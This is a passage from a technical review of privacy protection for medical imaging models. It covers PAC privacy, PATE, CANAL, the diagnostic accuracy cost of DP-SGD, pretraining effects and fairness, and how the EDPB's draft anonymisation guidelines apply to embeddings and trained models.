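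Suppose a hospital releases the embedding of one patient chosen at random from 10,000. The embeddings vary in ten directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, and are constant in all the others. For a budget of I = 0.5, the formula gives a noise vector about 1 long, compared with 220 in the earlier local DP example. The attacker's chance of naming the patient can then rise from 0.01% to at most 8.6%. A budget of 0.005 lowers that limit to 0.23% but makes the noise ten times as long.

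These success rates are averages, so one patient can still be completely exposed. Suppose there is an eleventh direction in which 9,999 patients have the value 0 and one has the value 1. The standard deviation in this direction is only 0.01, so with a budget of 0.5, the formula adds noise there with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The unusual patient is then ten noise standard deviations from everyone else, and anyone who knows about this feature can recognise the embedding. The PAC guarantee still holds because the hospital rarely picks this patient.

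Like other guarantees that assume a distribution, this one does not cover an attacker who knows more about the patient. Xiao and Devadas state that the bound must then be recalculated to account for that extra knowledge.

### Tossing a coin for each patient

The assumption about the distribution is much safer when the hospital creates the randomness itself. It can toss a coin for each patient and train only on those who get heads. The secret is then which patients were included, and the hospital knows the exact distribution of that secret. Every patient starts with a 50% chance of inclusion, so the limit on membership inference applies to each patient separately.

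*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses this approach to release noisy predictions for new images. The method reached 87.79% accuracy on small photographs with a budget of 2^−32 per prediction. A million predictions use a total budget of 1,000,000 × 2^−32 ≈ 0.00023. At that total, an attacker guessing whether a given photograph was in the training data would be right at most 51.08% of the time.

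Adding up the budgets like this required a new proof, because an attacker can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, and questions that are harmless separately may reveal a lot together. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises earlier results, which either excluded such attackers, required a new secret each time, or let the total grow with the square of the number of answers. Zhu and colleagues track what an ideal attacker would believe after each answer and use that to set the noise for the next one.

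They describe the result as matching DP with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001, but this comparison covers only the average success of membership inference. A PAC budget of 0.00023 would also permit a method that reveals one patient's membership with certainty about once in 3,000 runs, while δ = 0.00001 permits this only about once in 100,000 runs. The Gaussian noise doesn't cause such disclosures, but the budget alone doesn't rule them out.

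### Many teachers and one noisy vote

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) obtains an ordinary DP guarantee without analysing the networks. It divides the patients into separate groups and trains a "teacher" network on each. The teachers vote on the diagnosis for a non-private image, and a trusted party adds noise to the vote counts before releasing the winning diagnosis. A student network learns from many such answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bounded sensitivity comes from the voting, not from any stability in the teachers.

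Suppose 200 of 250 teachers say that a lung has collapsed and 50 say that it has not. Replacing one patient, however unusual the scan, can change only one teacher's vote, so the count could become 199 to 51. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count hides this change, and the majority answer still wins 99.6% of the time. With only three teachers, the same noise would make even a unanimous vote almost a coin toss.

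The same patient can influence the vote on every image, so each answer adds to the privacy cost. For Gaussian noise, the cost of an answer is

ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

where Δ is the sensitivity and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The costs add up, and a total of ρ gives a DP guarantee with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Changing one vote moves the pair of counts by a distance of √2, so each answer in the example adds 0.000625 to the total privacy loss. With δ = 0.00001, that total converts to an ε of 1.8 after 100 answers and 6.0 after 1,000.

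PATE protects the teachers' training patients and assumes that each belongs to only one group. A patient treated at two hospitals could influence two teachers, which would increase the sensitivity. PATE also releases diagnoses instead of features, so the student receives less information from each image.

### Sharing teachers' features with CANAL

*CANAL* (Butt, Feng and Tian, 2026) extends this idea to features for medical segmentation, the task of outlining an abnormality in an image. Several hospitals each train a teacher on their own patients. Another hospital supplies non-private query images, and every teacher computes features for each one. A trusted party averages the teachers' features, adds Gaussian noise once and saves the result. The student then trains on the saved features and on its own labelled images.

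The features form a stack of grids called channels. The method clips every channel to a limit and rescales it to a length of at most 1. Replacing one patient changes at most one of the K teachers, so it moves the average for a channel by at most 2/K.

CANAL also adds less noise to more important channels. It measures a channel's importance by how strongly small changes in it affect the segmentation error, then makes the noise proportional to one over the fourth root of that importance. A channel 16 times as important as another therefore gets half as much noise. Butt and colleagues prove that this allocation minimises the weighted damage for a fixed privacy budget.

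They also count the clipping limits and importance scores against the privacy budget, since both come from teacher models trained on private data. They allocate 10% of the budget to the limits, 5% to the scores and 85% to the features.

The experiments used three teachers on skin lesion photographs, colonoscopy images and breast ultrasound scans. The table compares CANAL with adding equal noise to every channel. Each score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100% is perfect.

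| Images | Equal noise, ε = 2 | CANAL, ε = 2 | Equal noise, ε = 8 | CANAL, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 83.75% | 84.17% | 83.94% | 84.52% |
| Colonoscopy | 73.08% | 73.56% | 73.71% | 74.98% |
| Breast ultrasound | 63.00% | 64.27% | 66.20% | 67.01% |

CANAL was better every time, though Butt and colleagues acknowledge that several of the margins are small. They report no score for a student trained only on its own labelled images, so it is unclear how much the noisy features helped.

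They also attacked the features of the skin images. Without noise, membership inference had a perfect AUC of 1.0, and rebuilt images had a structural similarity of 0.65 to the originals. With CANAL, the AUC was 0.499 and the similarity 0.037 at ε = 2, compared with 0.495 and 0.029 at ε = 8. Both attacks failed, but the tests could not distinguish the two guarantees. The similarity was even slightly lower at ε = 8, where there was less noise.

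### Who gets epsilon 2?

Butt and colleagues first describe the protected person as the patient whose image goes through the teacher. The method releases each image's features once, so they count one release against the privacy budget. Later they state that the query images are not private and that the guarantee protects the patients whose data trained the teachers. Those patients' data influence the features of every query image, so counting one release doesn't cover them.

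At ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the total privacy budget is ρ = 0.080. The features get 0.068 of this, which covers one query image. With 1,000 query images, the features use ρ = 68, and the formula gives an ε of about 124 for a patient whose data trained a teacher. For the same number of images, a claimed ε of 8 becomes about 1,095. With 20 query images, the claimed ε of 2 would rise to about 9.

The appendices do not resolve this. One gives the procedure, which draws new noise for every query image without adding up the privacy loss. The other proves that the division of noise between channels is optimal for a given privacy budget, but does not cover how many times that budget is used.

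CANAL improves on earlier methods by saving the noisy features. Those methods drew fresh noise each time the student processed an image, so 100 passes through the images produced 100 times as many releases as one pass. CANAL still makes one release per query image.

The stated ε doesn't hold under the first description either. If the protected person is the patient in the query image, replacing that image changes the features from all three teachers, not just one. The average can then move by 2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the privacy loss from the features by nine and raises ε from 2 to about 6. The image-rebuilding attack tests this kind of privacy, because it tries to recover the query image. Its failure is only weak evidence that the patients whose data trained the teachers are protected.

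The privacy accounting for the clipping limits and importance scores also has a gap. The right amount of noise depends on how far one patient could change these numbers, and Butt and colleagues give no bound on that change. Without one, setting aside part of the privacy budget cannot produce a guarantee. One training patient could alter a teacher's weights and so affect its score on every image, and nothing limits the size of a score. Averaging over many images therefore doesn't ensure the low sensitivity that they claim for the importance scores.

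CANAL may leak less than an ε of 124 would allow, because one patient probably changes a teacher's features far less than the proof has to assume. But nobody has proved a smaller limit on that change.

The method could be repaired by setting the clipping limits from public data, capping each image's contribution to the importance scores, bounding how far one patient can change those scores, and counting the privacy loss from every query image. To keep ε at 2 with 1,000 query images, the noise would need to be about 32 times as large. More teachers would reduce the noise, since each patient would have less influence on the average, but returning to the level used in the experiments would take about 95 hospitals instead of three.

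## How much diagnostic accuracy does a formal guarantee cost?

DP-SGD's proof is much better tested than those of the methods that share features. DP-SGD protects the patients whose data trained the model, but its clipping and noise make the model less accurate.

In 2021, Ziller and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier with an ε of about 0.5, and its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.84. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies published up to March 2025 and concludes that models for scans usually stay close to normal accuracy at an ε of about 10, but often lose a lot of accuracy at an ε of about 1.

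Individual results vary a lot. A skin photograph classifier's accuracy fell from 69% to 43% at ε = 3, while a brain MRI classifier's fell only from 90% to 82% at ε = 1. A classifier of tissue slides scored higher at ε = 2.9 (81%) than at ε = 10 (78%). A lower ε means more noise, which should not help, so this difference may be chance variation between training runs.

### What the larger studies measured

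Three larger studies give clearer evidence. In 2024, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained one network to read chest radiographs and another to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained networks to recognise five findings in each of five radiograph collections (*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, 2026). Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues proposed medical benchmarks for private training, including EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease (*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, 2025).

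The table shows the diagnostic AUC. The third and fourth rows give averages over the five collections for the same type of network, pretrained on different images.

| Study and data | Training images | Protected unit | No DP | ε about 1 | ε of 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2024: chest radiographs | 153,502 | Image | 0.897 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| The same study: pancreatic CT | 975 | Patient | 0.997 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
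| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2026: network that started from radiographs | 12,000 to 137,902 | Image | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.830 |
| The same study: network that started from everyday photographs | 12,000 to 137,902 | Image | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.726 |
| Mokhtari and colleagues: EyePACS, best private network | 35,126 | Image | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.808 |

The CT task was easy, with a nearly perfect score before any noise was added, so the CT result may not be the most impressive, even though it protects whole patients and has the smallest training set. At ε = 0.29, the AUC fell to 0.868, compared with 0.831 for the radiographs. The CT guarantee also allows a δ of 0.001, more than 100 times the δ for the radiographs.

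The guarantees in the other rows protect single images. No one has measured how much a patient-level guarantee would reduce diagnostic accuracy on these radiograph collections. The reduction would probably be larger, because the guarantee would have to cover all of a patient's images, and ChestX-ray14, for example, has an average of 3.6 per patient.

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the baseline. On EyePACS, the private network at ε = 8 scores only 0.028 lower than the same network trained without DP. But Mokhtari and colleagues also list a non-private model that reached 0.951, so a hospital that chose the private network over that model would lose 0.143.

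### Why more patients and larger batches help

If DP-SGD clips each image's gradient to a maximum length of C, the sum of the gradients from 128 images is at most 128C long. Adding noise with a standard deviation of C to each of n parameters produces a noise vector about C√n long. For a network with 49.5 million parameters, that is about 7,000C, or 55 times the maximum length of the sum. Training can still work because the noise points in a different random direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the useful parts of the gradients add up.

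Training on more patients reduces the loss of accuracy because each patient enters fewer batches. Each patient then loses less privacy, so the same ε requires less noise. In the 2024 study, each radiograph had a 0.08% chance of entering a given batch, compared with 31% for each CT scan.

The effect of larger batches is less simple. As a rule of thumb, the total privacy loss is proportional to

q × √T / σ

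where q is the chance that an image enters a batch, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise relative to the clipping limit. Suppose a hospital makes its batches four times as large but keeps the same number of passes through the data. Then q is four times as large and T is a quarter of what it was, so σ has to double. The noise is now twice as large but spread over four times as many images, which halves the noise in the average gradient. The disadvantage is that the network takes only a quarter as many steps.

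Mokhtari and colleagues saw both effects when they increased the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096. The change helped in 80% of their experiments on CheXpert, a large radiograph collection, but not on EyePACS, which has about a sixth as many training images. They suspect that the EyePACS networks were trained for too few steps, and more passes through the data made large batches useful for one type of network.

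### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining a network on other data first leaves it less to learn from the private data, so it needs fewer of the noisy steps. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared several starting points for the same network. At an ε of at most 1, a network that started from random weights had an average AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing. Pretraining on everyday photographs raised this to 0.668 with labelled images and 0.732 with a newer method that needs no labels. Pretraining on chest radiographs from another hospital raised it to 0.821. Without DP, the three pretrained networks differed much less, with average AUCs between 0.846 and 0.871.

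But the radiograph network also had the advantages of having learned the same five findings in pretraining and of using half the learning rate of the others in private training. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after its first pass through the data, and all seven had started from radiographs. Much of the accuracy in those runs probably came from the pretraining patients, not the patients whom DP protected.

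Radiographs used for pretraining are also patients' data, although researchers usually call pretraining data "public". To protect these patients too, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated the pretraining with DP at ε = 7.93. The average AUC after private training at ε ≤ 1 was then 0.772, down from 0.821 but still higher than after pretraining on everyday photographs. The two ε values apply to different people, so they add up only for someone who is in both datasets.

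Privacy losses add up when several stages of training use the same patients. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) describes a medical chatbot that learns from conversations between doctors and patients in three stages. If the ε values are simply added and each stage gets an equal share, a total ε of 3 leaves only 1 for each stage.

Training fewer parameters also reduces the noise. LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained network and trains small additions to it, roughly halved the loss of diagnostic accuracy on the two collections tested. On CheXpert, the radiograph network scored 0.835 without DP. At ε ≤ 1, it scored 0.780 with full training and 0.810 with LoRA.

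Pretraining on unrelated images is a less reliable remedy. When Mokhtari and colleagues trained simple classifiers on fixed features of CheXpert images, hand-designed features that need no training data worked best at ε = 1, and features from networks pretrained on internet images were better only at larger privacy budgets. In the radiograph study, pretraining on everyday photographs helped even at the strictest budget, but that study compared it with starting from random weights, not with hand-designed features. Several techniques that had greatly improved private training on everyday photographs gave mixed results on medical images.

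### Is the damage in the encoder or the classifier?

A low score after private training could mean that the encoder no longer captures signs of disease. It could also mean that the encoder still captures them but the final classifier uses them badly. Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, developed a way to tell these apart:

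1. Train the encoder and classifier together with DP-SGD, and measure the AUC of the whole model.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the classifier and train a new linear classifier on the embeddings.
3. Measure the AUC again. The improvement is called the utilisation gap, and it shows how much diagnostic information the original classifier failed to use.

They applied this to PadChest, a collection of 110,525 radiographs from 67,205 patients, with a guarantee for single images. Each cell lists the AUC of the whole model, then the AUC with the new classifier.

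| Pretraining | No DP | ε about 8 | ε about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 0.888 / 0.886 | 0.766 / 0.827 | 0.745 / 0.825 |
| Everyday photographs, no labels | 0.895 / 0.897 | 0.774 / 0.825 | 0.756 / 0.816 |
| Chest radiographs | 0.900 / 0.902 | 0.858 / 0.876 | 0.839 / 0.872 |

Across the three rows, a new classifier recovers roughly half of the loss caused by DP. In the first row, the whole model loses 0.143 at an ε of about 1, and the new classifier recovers 0.080 of that. Without DP, a new classifier makes almost no difference.

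Tightening the privacy budget ε from about 8 to about 1 hardly affects the encoder. In the first row of the table, the whole model loses another 0.021, but the score with the new classifier falls by only 0.002. Most of the damage to the encoder is already present at ε = 8. Even with a new classifier, though, the private encoders score 0.03 to 0.08 below the non-private ones at the strictest budget.

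The gap also appeared on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. On PadChest it was largest for pneumonia, at about 0.10 for all three kinds of pretraining.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured displacement, the average squared distance between an image's embeddings before and after training. For the network pretrained on radiographs, it was 0.1 without DP and about 1.4 with DP. Private training moved the embeddings much further but produced a worse model.

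Effective dimension measures how evenly the embeddings vary in different directions:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Four equal variances give an effective dimension of 4. If one variance is 97 and the other three are 1, the effective dimension is about 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. Noise did not consistently reduce the effective dimension of the embeddings. With labelled photographs, it fell from 7.8 to 3.4 at ε = 8.6, then rose to 9.2 at ε = 1.0. Across all the private models, displacement and effective dimension each correlated at most weakly with accuracy, so comparing classifiers is much more useful than either measure.

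If a hospital retrains the classifier on the same patients, the guarantee holds only if the new training is also private. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues leave the resulting privacy loss to future work. Another hospital could train a classifier on its own patients without weakening the guarantee for the original ones, but the guarantee wouldn't cover its own patients.

The study doesn't report how well a new classifier would do on the pretrained encoder before private training. Without that score, we can't tell whether private training improved the features or only damaged them less than it seemed. The reported epsilons may also be too low, because each covers training only up to the selected model. According to the pretraining study, when researchers choose the best model after training ends, the guarantee that applies is the one for the whole run.

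### Small datasets and rare diseases

The choice of pretraining data matters most when a hospital has few images. VinDr-CXR, the smallest collection in the pretraining study, has 12,000 training images. On this collection at ε ≤ 1, the score fell from 0.885 to 0.594 for the network pretrained on labelled photographs, but only from 0.943 to 0.905 for the one pretrained on radiographs.

DP limits how much a model can learn from a few patients with a rare disease, and better training methods can't remove this limit. DP bounds the influence of each patient, so it also bounds the influence of a few patients together. With pure DP and ε = 0.3, three patients can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5. Suppose only these three have a certain disease, and training without them has a 1% chance of producing a model that recognises it. Training with them then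 has at most about a 2.5% chance. To raise the chance further, the hospital has to use other data about the disease or accept a larger ε.

There is little direct evidence on how much diagnostic accuracy falls for rare diseases in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the 2024 radiograph study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues as showing that accuracy fell most for complex or rare conditions, but the study found almost no correlation between the number of cases and the loss of accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall more for findings that were already difficult to detect. At ε = 7.89, the AUC fell by 0.038 for congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. None of the eight findings was really rare, as even the least common appeared in about 6.5% of the test images.

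### Do some groups of patients lose more?

In the 2024 study, a group's size did not reliably predict how much accuracy it lost, although noise could widen differences between groups because a small group contributes fewer gradients. Patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the training radiographs, yet their AUC fell by 0.052 at ε = 0.29, compared with 0.069 for patients aged 80 or over. Women supplied about a third of the images, and their AUC fell slightly less than men's. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' radiographs are easier to read because they cooperate better and have fewer other illnesses.

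They conclude that private training largely does not amplify discrimination. Their results support this better at moderate privacy budgets than at the strictest one. Without DP, the share of correct predictions was 4.0 percentage points higher for under-30s than for the comparison group, and at ε = 0.29 it was 7.1 points higher. On CT scans, the network was less accurate for women at every privacy level, including without DP, and the difference showed no clear trend.

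The 2026 pretraining study also found larger differences by age than by sex. With pretraining on radiographs, the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups grew from 0.039 without DP to 0.044 at ε ≤ 1. With pretraining on unlabelled photographs it grew from 0.050 to 0.062, but with labelled photographs it shrank from 0.066 to 0.062.

A smaller gap between groups can mean that the model performs poorly for every group. The network that started from random weights had the smallest age gap, 0.036, because it was close to guessing in every group. The AUC of the worst-off group is more informative. At ε ≤ 1, it averaged 0.782 with pretraining on radiographs and 0.613 with pretraining on labelled photographs. Patients aged 70 or over were usually the worst-off group.

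There is little evidence beyond chest radiographs. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness under DP. In one of them, on speech disorders, private training harmed some age groups more than others. Few studies look at race, or at combined groups such as older women.

### Are very large budgets worth having?

Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, argue that hospitals should use DP even when a small ε would reduce accuracy too much. For medical models trained at different privacy budgets, they compared accuracy with the proven limits on reconstruction risk and the results of actual reconstruction attacks. With very large budgets, the attacks failed and the models lost almost no accuracy. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent.

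The objection is that this returns to empirical reasoning. At such budgets the theorem rules out almost nothing, so the evidence of safety is that the attacks tried so far have failed, as it is for feature-space methods. Membership inference may also still succeed when reconstruction fails.

The protection guaranteed by a large ε depends on what the attacker already knows. Under pure DP, a release can multiply the chance of a successful reconstruction by at most e^ε, which is about 485 million at ε = 20. An attacker who would otherwise succeed once in a trillion attempts can then succeed at most about once in 2,000, which is still a useful limit. But if the attacker has already narrowed the image down to ten candidates, the same guarantee gives no useful limit. Supporters of large privacy budgets can therefore cite a proven limit as well as failed attacks, but only if they can justify an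 assumption about the attacker's prior knowledge. If ε is large enough, the limit is useless even for the lowest realistic starting chance.

Training with a large privacy budget is still better than training without noise if it barely reduces accuracy. Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD with a meaningless formal guarantee resisted their attacks better than other defences of similar accuracy. That is a good reason to use it, but a hospital should describe the protection as empirical.

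Hospitals with well-matched pretrained networks may also gain little from moderately relaxing a strict privacy budget. In the pretraining study, raising the limit on ε from 1 to 9 improved the radiograph network's average AUC by only about 0.01, leaving it about 0.04 below the result of training without DP. Noise causes only part of that remaining loss, because the private runs also used a lower learning rate and did not train on rotated or mirrored copies of the images.

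### Comparing the cost with feature-space methods

On ChestX-ray14, training on images altered by *LAPIS* reduced the diagnostic AUC by 0.026, while training with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 1 reduced it by 0.057, even with radiograph pretraining. These losses are not directly comparable, because *LAPIS* is meant to protect the patients in released images from linkage, whereas DP-SGD protects the patients whose images trained a released model. The two studies also used different networks to predict different findings.

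Most published comparisons have this problem, because feature-space studies usually release images or embeddings, while DP studies usually release a model. Even two DP results may not be comparable if one protects images and the other protects patients. *CANAL* and its equal-noise baseline at least address the same threat, although the stated ε is wrong for both.

A fair comparison with DP-SGD would train two networks on the same patients, one using anonymised images and the other using the original images with DP-SGD, and release only the networks. Membership inference could then measure the leakage from each. Aerni and colleagues compared privacy defences in a similar way, but with everyday photographs.

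If a hospital wants to release an embedding for each patient, the fair comparison is with local DP, which limits the balanced accuracy of a yes-or-no diagnosis to 73% at ε = 1. The modest loss of accuracy under DP-SGD therefore doesn't show that the hospital could publish formally protected embeddings with a similarly small loss.

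## What do regulators ask of a claim that data are anonymous?

The law partly determines whether a hospital may publish its embeddings or its model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but does not apply to anonymous data. In the United States, the health privacy rule known as HIPAA lets hospitals share patient data freely after de-identifying them in one of two approved ways.

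The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July 2026. The draft updates an opinion from 2014. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and no final version had appeared by early December. The final version may take a while, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on when an organisation's legitimate interests justify using personal data, took just over two years to go from draft to final text. The law may also change. In July, the law firm SKW Schwarz noted that EU talks on amending the GDPR were continuing and touched on the concept of personal data.

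Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising company that recognises the same device on several websites and so identifies its user. Matching two scans of an unnamed patient could therefore count as identification in some circumstances. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

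### Isolation, linkage and inference

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous.

No Record Isolation means that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a dataset that lists the sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis of five patients. The dataset fails because all five combinations are different. A "record" here is everything in the data known to relate to the same person, such as several photographs of one face. In differential privacy (DP) terms, the EDPB is concerned with patients rather than single images.

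No Linkage means that nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. A probable match counts as a link, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB expects data to pass if nobody has recorded them elsewhere and they don't correlate with similar information about the person. Its examples of such data include a bodily state that varies over time and many patients share. The anatomy in a scan is nearly the opposite, because it is stable and other clinics may have recorded it.

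Adding noise to data does not by itself show that they are anonymous. The EDPB warns that it is hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent linkage, "since noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways". This fits the *LAPIS* experiment in which attackers could still link most radiographs after noise had been added to the whole code. By contrast, noise calibrated to a proven sensitivity puts a known limit on what any attacker can learn.

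No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the population. For example, a bank might learn from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer. The conclusion may hurt the customer, but the records can still pass the test because the customer was never in them. A dataset can fail if it allows membership inference. For example, anyone who can work out that Alex's data went into a dataset about a rowing club has learned that Alex is a member.

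Data that pass all three criteria count as anonymous, although Sidley points out that the draft's wording varies from "can be presumed anonymous" to "may be anonymous". If data fail one criterion, the hospital has to examine whether the weakness allows someone to identify a patient, because failing does not automatically make the data personal.

### An average is not enough

Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Some people may be better protected than others, but if the likelihood is more than insignificant for anyone, the hospital must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the exposed records separately.

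An average attack AUC near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of anonymity. Knolle and colleagues found such averages in datasets where a small group of patients was almost completely exposed. Those datasets were used to train models, and the EDPB applies the same standard to models.

The EDPB doesn't count every correct inference as a successful attack. In one of its examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right, but can't tell which one. This doesn't violate the No Inference criterion, because the attacker has no basis for treating any particular employee differently.

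The distinction matters for the attack that matched radiographs to written reports. It failed for nearly all images, but the attacker could pick out a small group in which about two-thirds of the matches were correct. The result for this group is closer to what the EDPB asks about, because the attacker knows which matches to trust. Whether being right two-thirds of the time is enough depends on what the attacker could do with a match.

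### Whose capabilities count?

The hospital can apply the criteria in two ways. In the contextual approach, it considers everyone who might obtain the data, including rogue employees and hackers, and asks what other information, money and technology each of them could reasonably use. In the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between these people and asks whether identification is possible at all.

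The simplified approach may lead a hospital to treat anonymous data as personal. With the contextual approach, a hospital may instead treat personal data as anonymous because it overlooked someone who has a named scan. The EDPB allows hospitals to start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one to examine any problems they find.

One of its examples concerns a research institute with a table of patients' sex, year of birth, partial postcode and diagnosis. Anyone who knows these details about a person, and knows that the person is in the table, could link that person to their record. The institute concludes that hackers, officials and its own staff might see the table, but none of them would know who was in it. A relative might know that a person is in the table, but is very unlikely to obtain it.

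A researcher's signed agreement not to identify patients counts for little in this analysis. Many hospitals require one, and users of the Boston chest X-ray embeddings must sign one. The EDPB accepts that a legal prohibition can make an attack unlikely, unless there is evidence that people would break it. It does not treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition, and says that contracts should only complement technical measures.

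The EDPB also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motivation is hard to assess and can change. This weakens the argument by Santos and colleagues that linkage is unlikely without deliberate intent. Their point about the need for outside data still matters, because the cost and difficulty of getting those data affect which attacks are realistic. But the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce both, and it recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment.

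### Anonymous for one holder, personal for another

The contextual approach reflects a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a compensation decision. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code on each instead of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to the people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data no matter who held them, because the information needed to make that link existed.

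The CJEU disagreed. The comments were personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who might be able to identify the authors, they would be personal data for that transfer and for the new recipient. The SRB still had to tell the authors that their comments would go to Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, which were personal data for the SRB.

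A hospital might be able to send coded embeddings to a research institute on the same basis if the institute acts independently and has no realistic way to obtain other scans of the patients. If the institute only processes the embeddings on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB assesses them from the hospital's perspective, and a hospital that keeps the scans can recompute the embeddings.

But an embedding is easier to trace to a person than the comments Deloitte received. Deloitte would have needed a list of codes that only the SRB held. For an embedding, the encoder and another scan of the same patient can be enough, and a second hospital may have both. If the first hospital publishes the embeddings online, it has to consider every such hospital a recipient.

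### With and without John Smith

Paragraph 71 of the EDPB's draft explains how to decide whether an inference relies on someone's data. Ideally, this is done by tracing how the inference works. If this is impossible, as it often is with a neural network, the hospital can compare two versions of the release, one made from the original dataset D and the other from D′, a copy without any of that person's data.

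A footnote compares two releases, A(D) and A(D′), where A is the anonymisation process, D includes data about a person called John Smith, and D′ contains nothing about him. If an inference about him works in the same way with both releases, it comes from the population at large and not from his data. The definition of DP makes almost the same comparison and also treats general medical knowledge as harmless. Because D′ excludes all of John Smith's data, the footnote corresponds to patient-level DP.

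The EDPB's comparison tests one inference about one person in one dataset. A model could pass when the test is whether it reveals that John Smith has tuberculosis, but fail when the test is about HIV or another patient. DP limits how much including any one patient's data can change the probability of any set of results, whatever the dataset, so it covers inferences that nobody thought to test.

The EDPB also gives no number for how similar the two results must be. Suppose a hospital trains 100 models with John Smith's record and 100 without it. An attacker who examines each model concludes that Smith has HIV for 70 of the models trained with his record and 2 of those trained without it. This inference clearly relies on his record. If the rates are accurate, their ratio of 35 also rules out pure DP with an ε below ln 35, or about 3.6.

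If the attacker instead reached that conclusion from 5 models in the first group, the answer would be less clear. An ε of 1 allows an increase from 2% to 5.4%, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong guarantee. The EDPB asks whether the data significantly change what someone would believe, in a way that could affect an action, and leaves that judgement to the hospital. The hospital also has to train many models, because two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance.

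A release can pass either test and fail the other. One that states only whether each patient has a collapsed lung has an infinite ε if it is computed without noise. It might still satisfy the EDPB if many patients share each answer and nobody can tell which answer belongs to whom. Conversely, a valid guarantee with a large ε can let an attacker become fairly sure that a patient was in the data, which is not an insignificant risk.

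### One embedding and one model

The table applies the three criteria to an unprotected embedding of one patient's scan and to a diagnostic model trained with patient-level DP.

| Criterion | Embedding | Model trained with DP |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails, because a list of 512 detailed numbers is almost certainly unique | Usually passes, because the model has no separate record for each patient |
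| No Linkage | Fails if someone with the encoder and another scan can match them reliably | Usually passes, because there is no patient record to match |
| No Inference | Fails if someone can connect the embedding to a patient and learn, for example, about a chest tube | Depends on ε and δ, which limit what the model reveals about each training patient |

Feature-space anonymisation does not help prevent record isolation, because an altered embedding is usually still unique. An embedding with enough noise for strong local DP is usually unique too, even though it reveals very little, so uniqueness is a poor guide to the risk from learned features. The hospital would have to rely on the further analysis that the EDPB requires when data fail the isolation test, and the outcome would probably depend on linkage.

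The EDPB (2024) gave more detailed advice on models in Opinion 28/2024. It says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities must assess each model individually. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, even by accident, must both be insignificant for every person whose data trained it.

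The opinion tells authorities to check whether developers used effective protection such as DP, but no single measure is conclusive. It also says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. This matches the technical point that a failed attack gives only a lower bound on leakage. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a hospital's employees can use.

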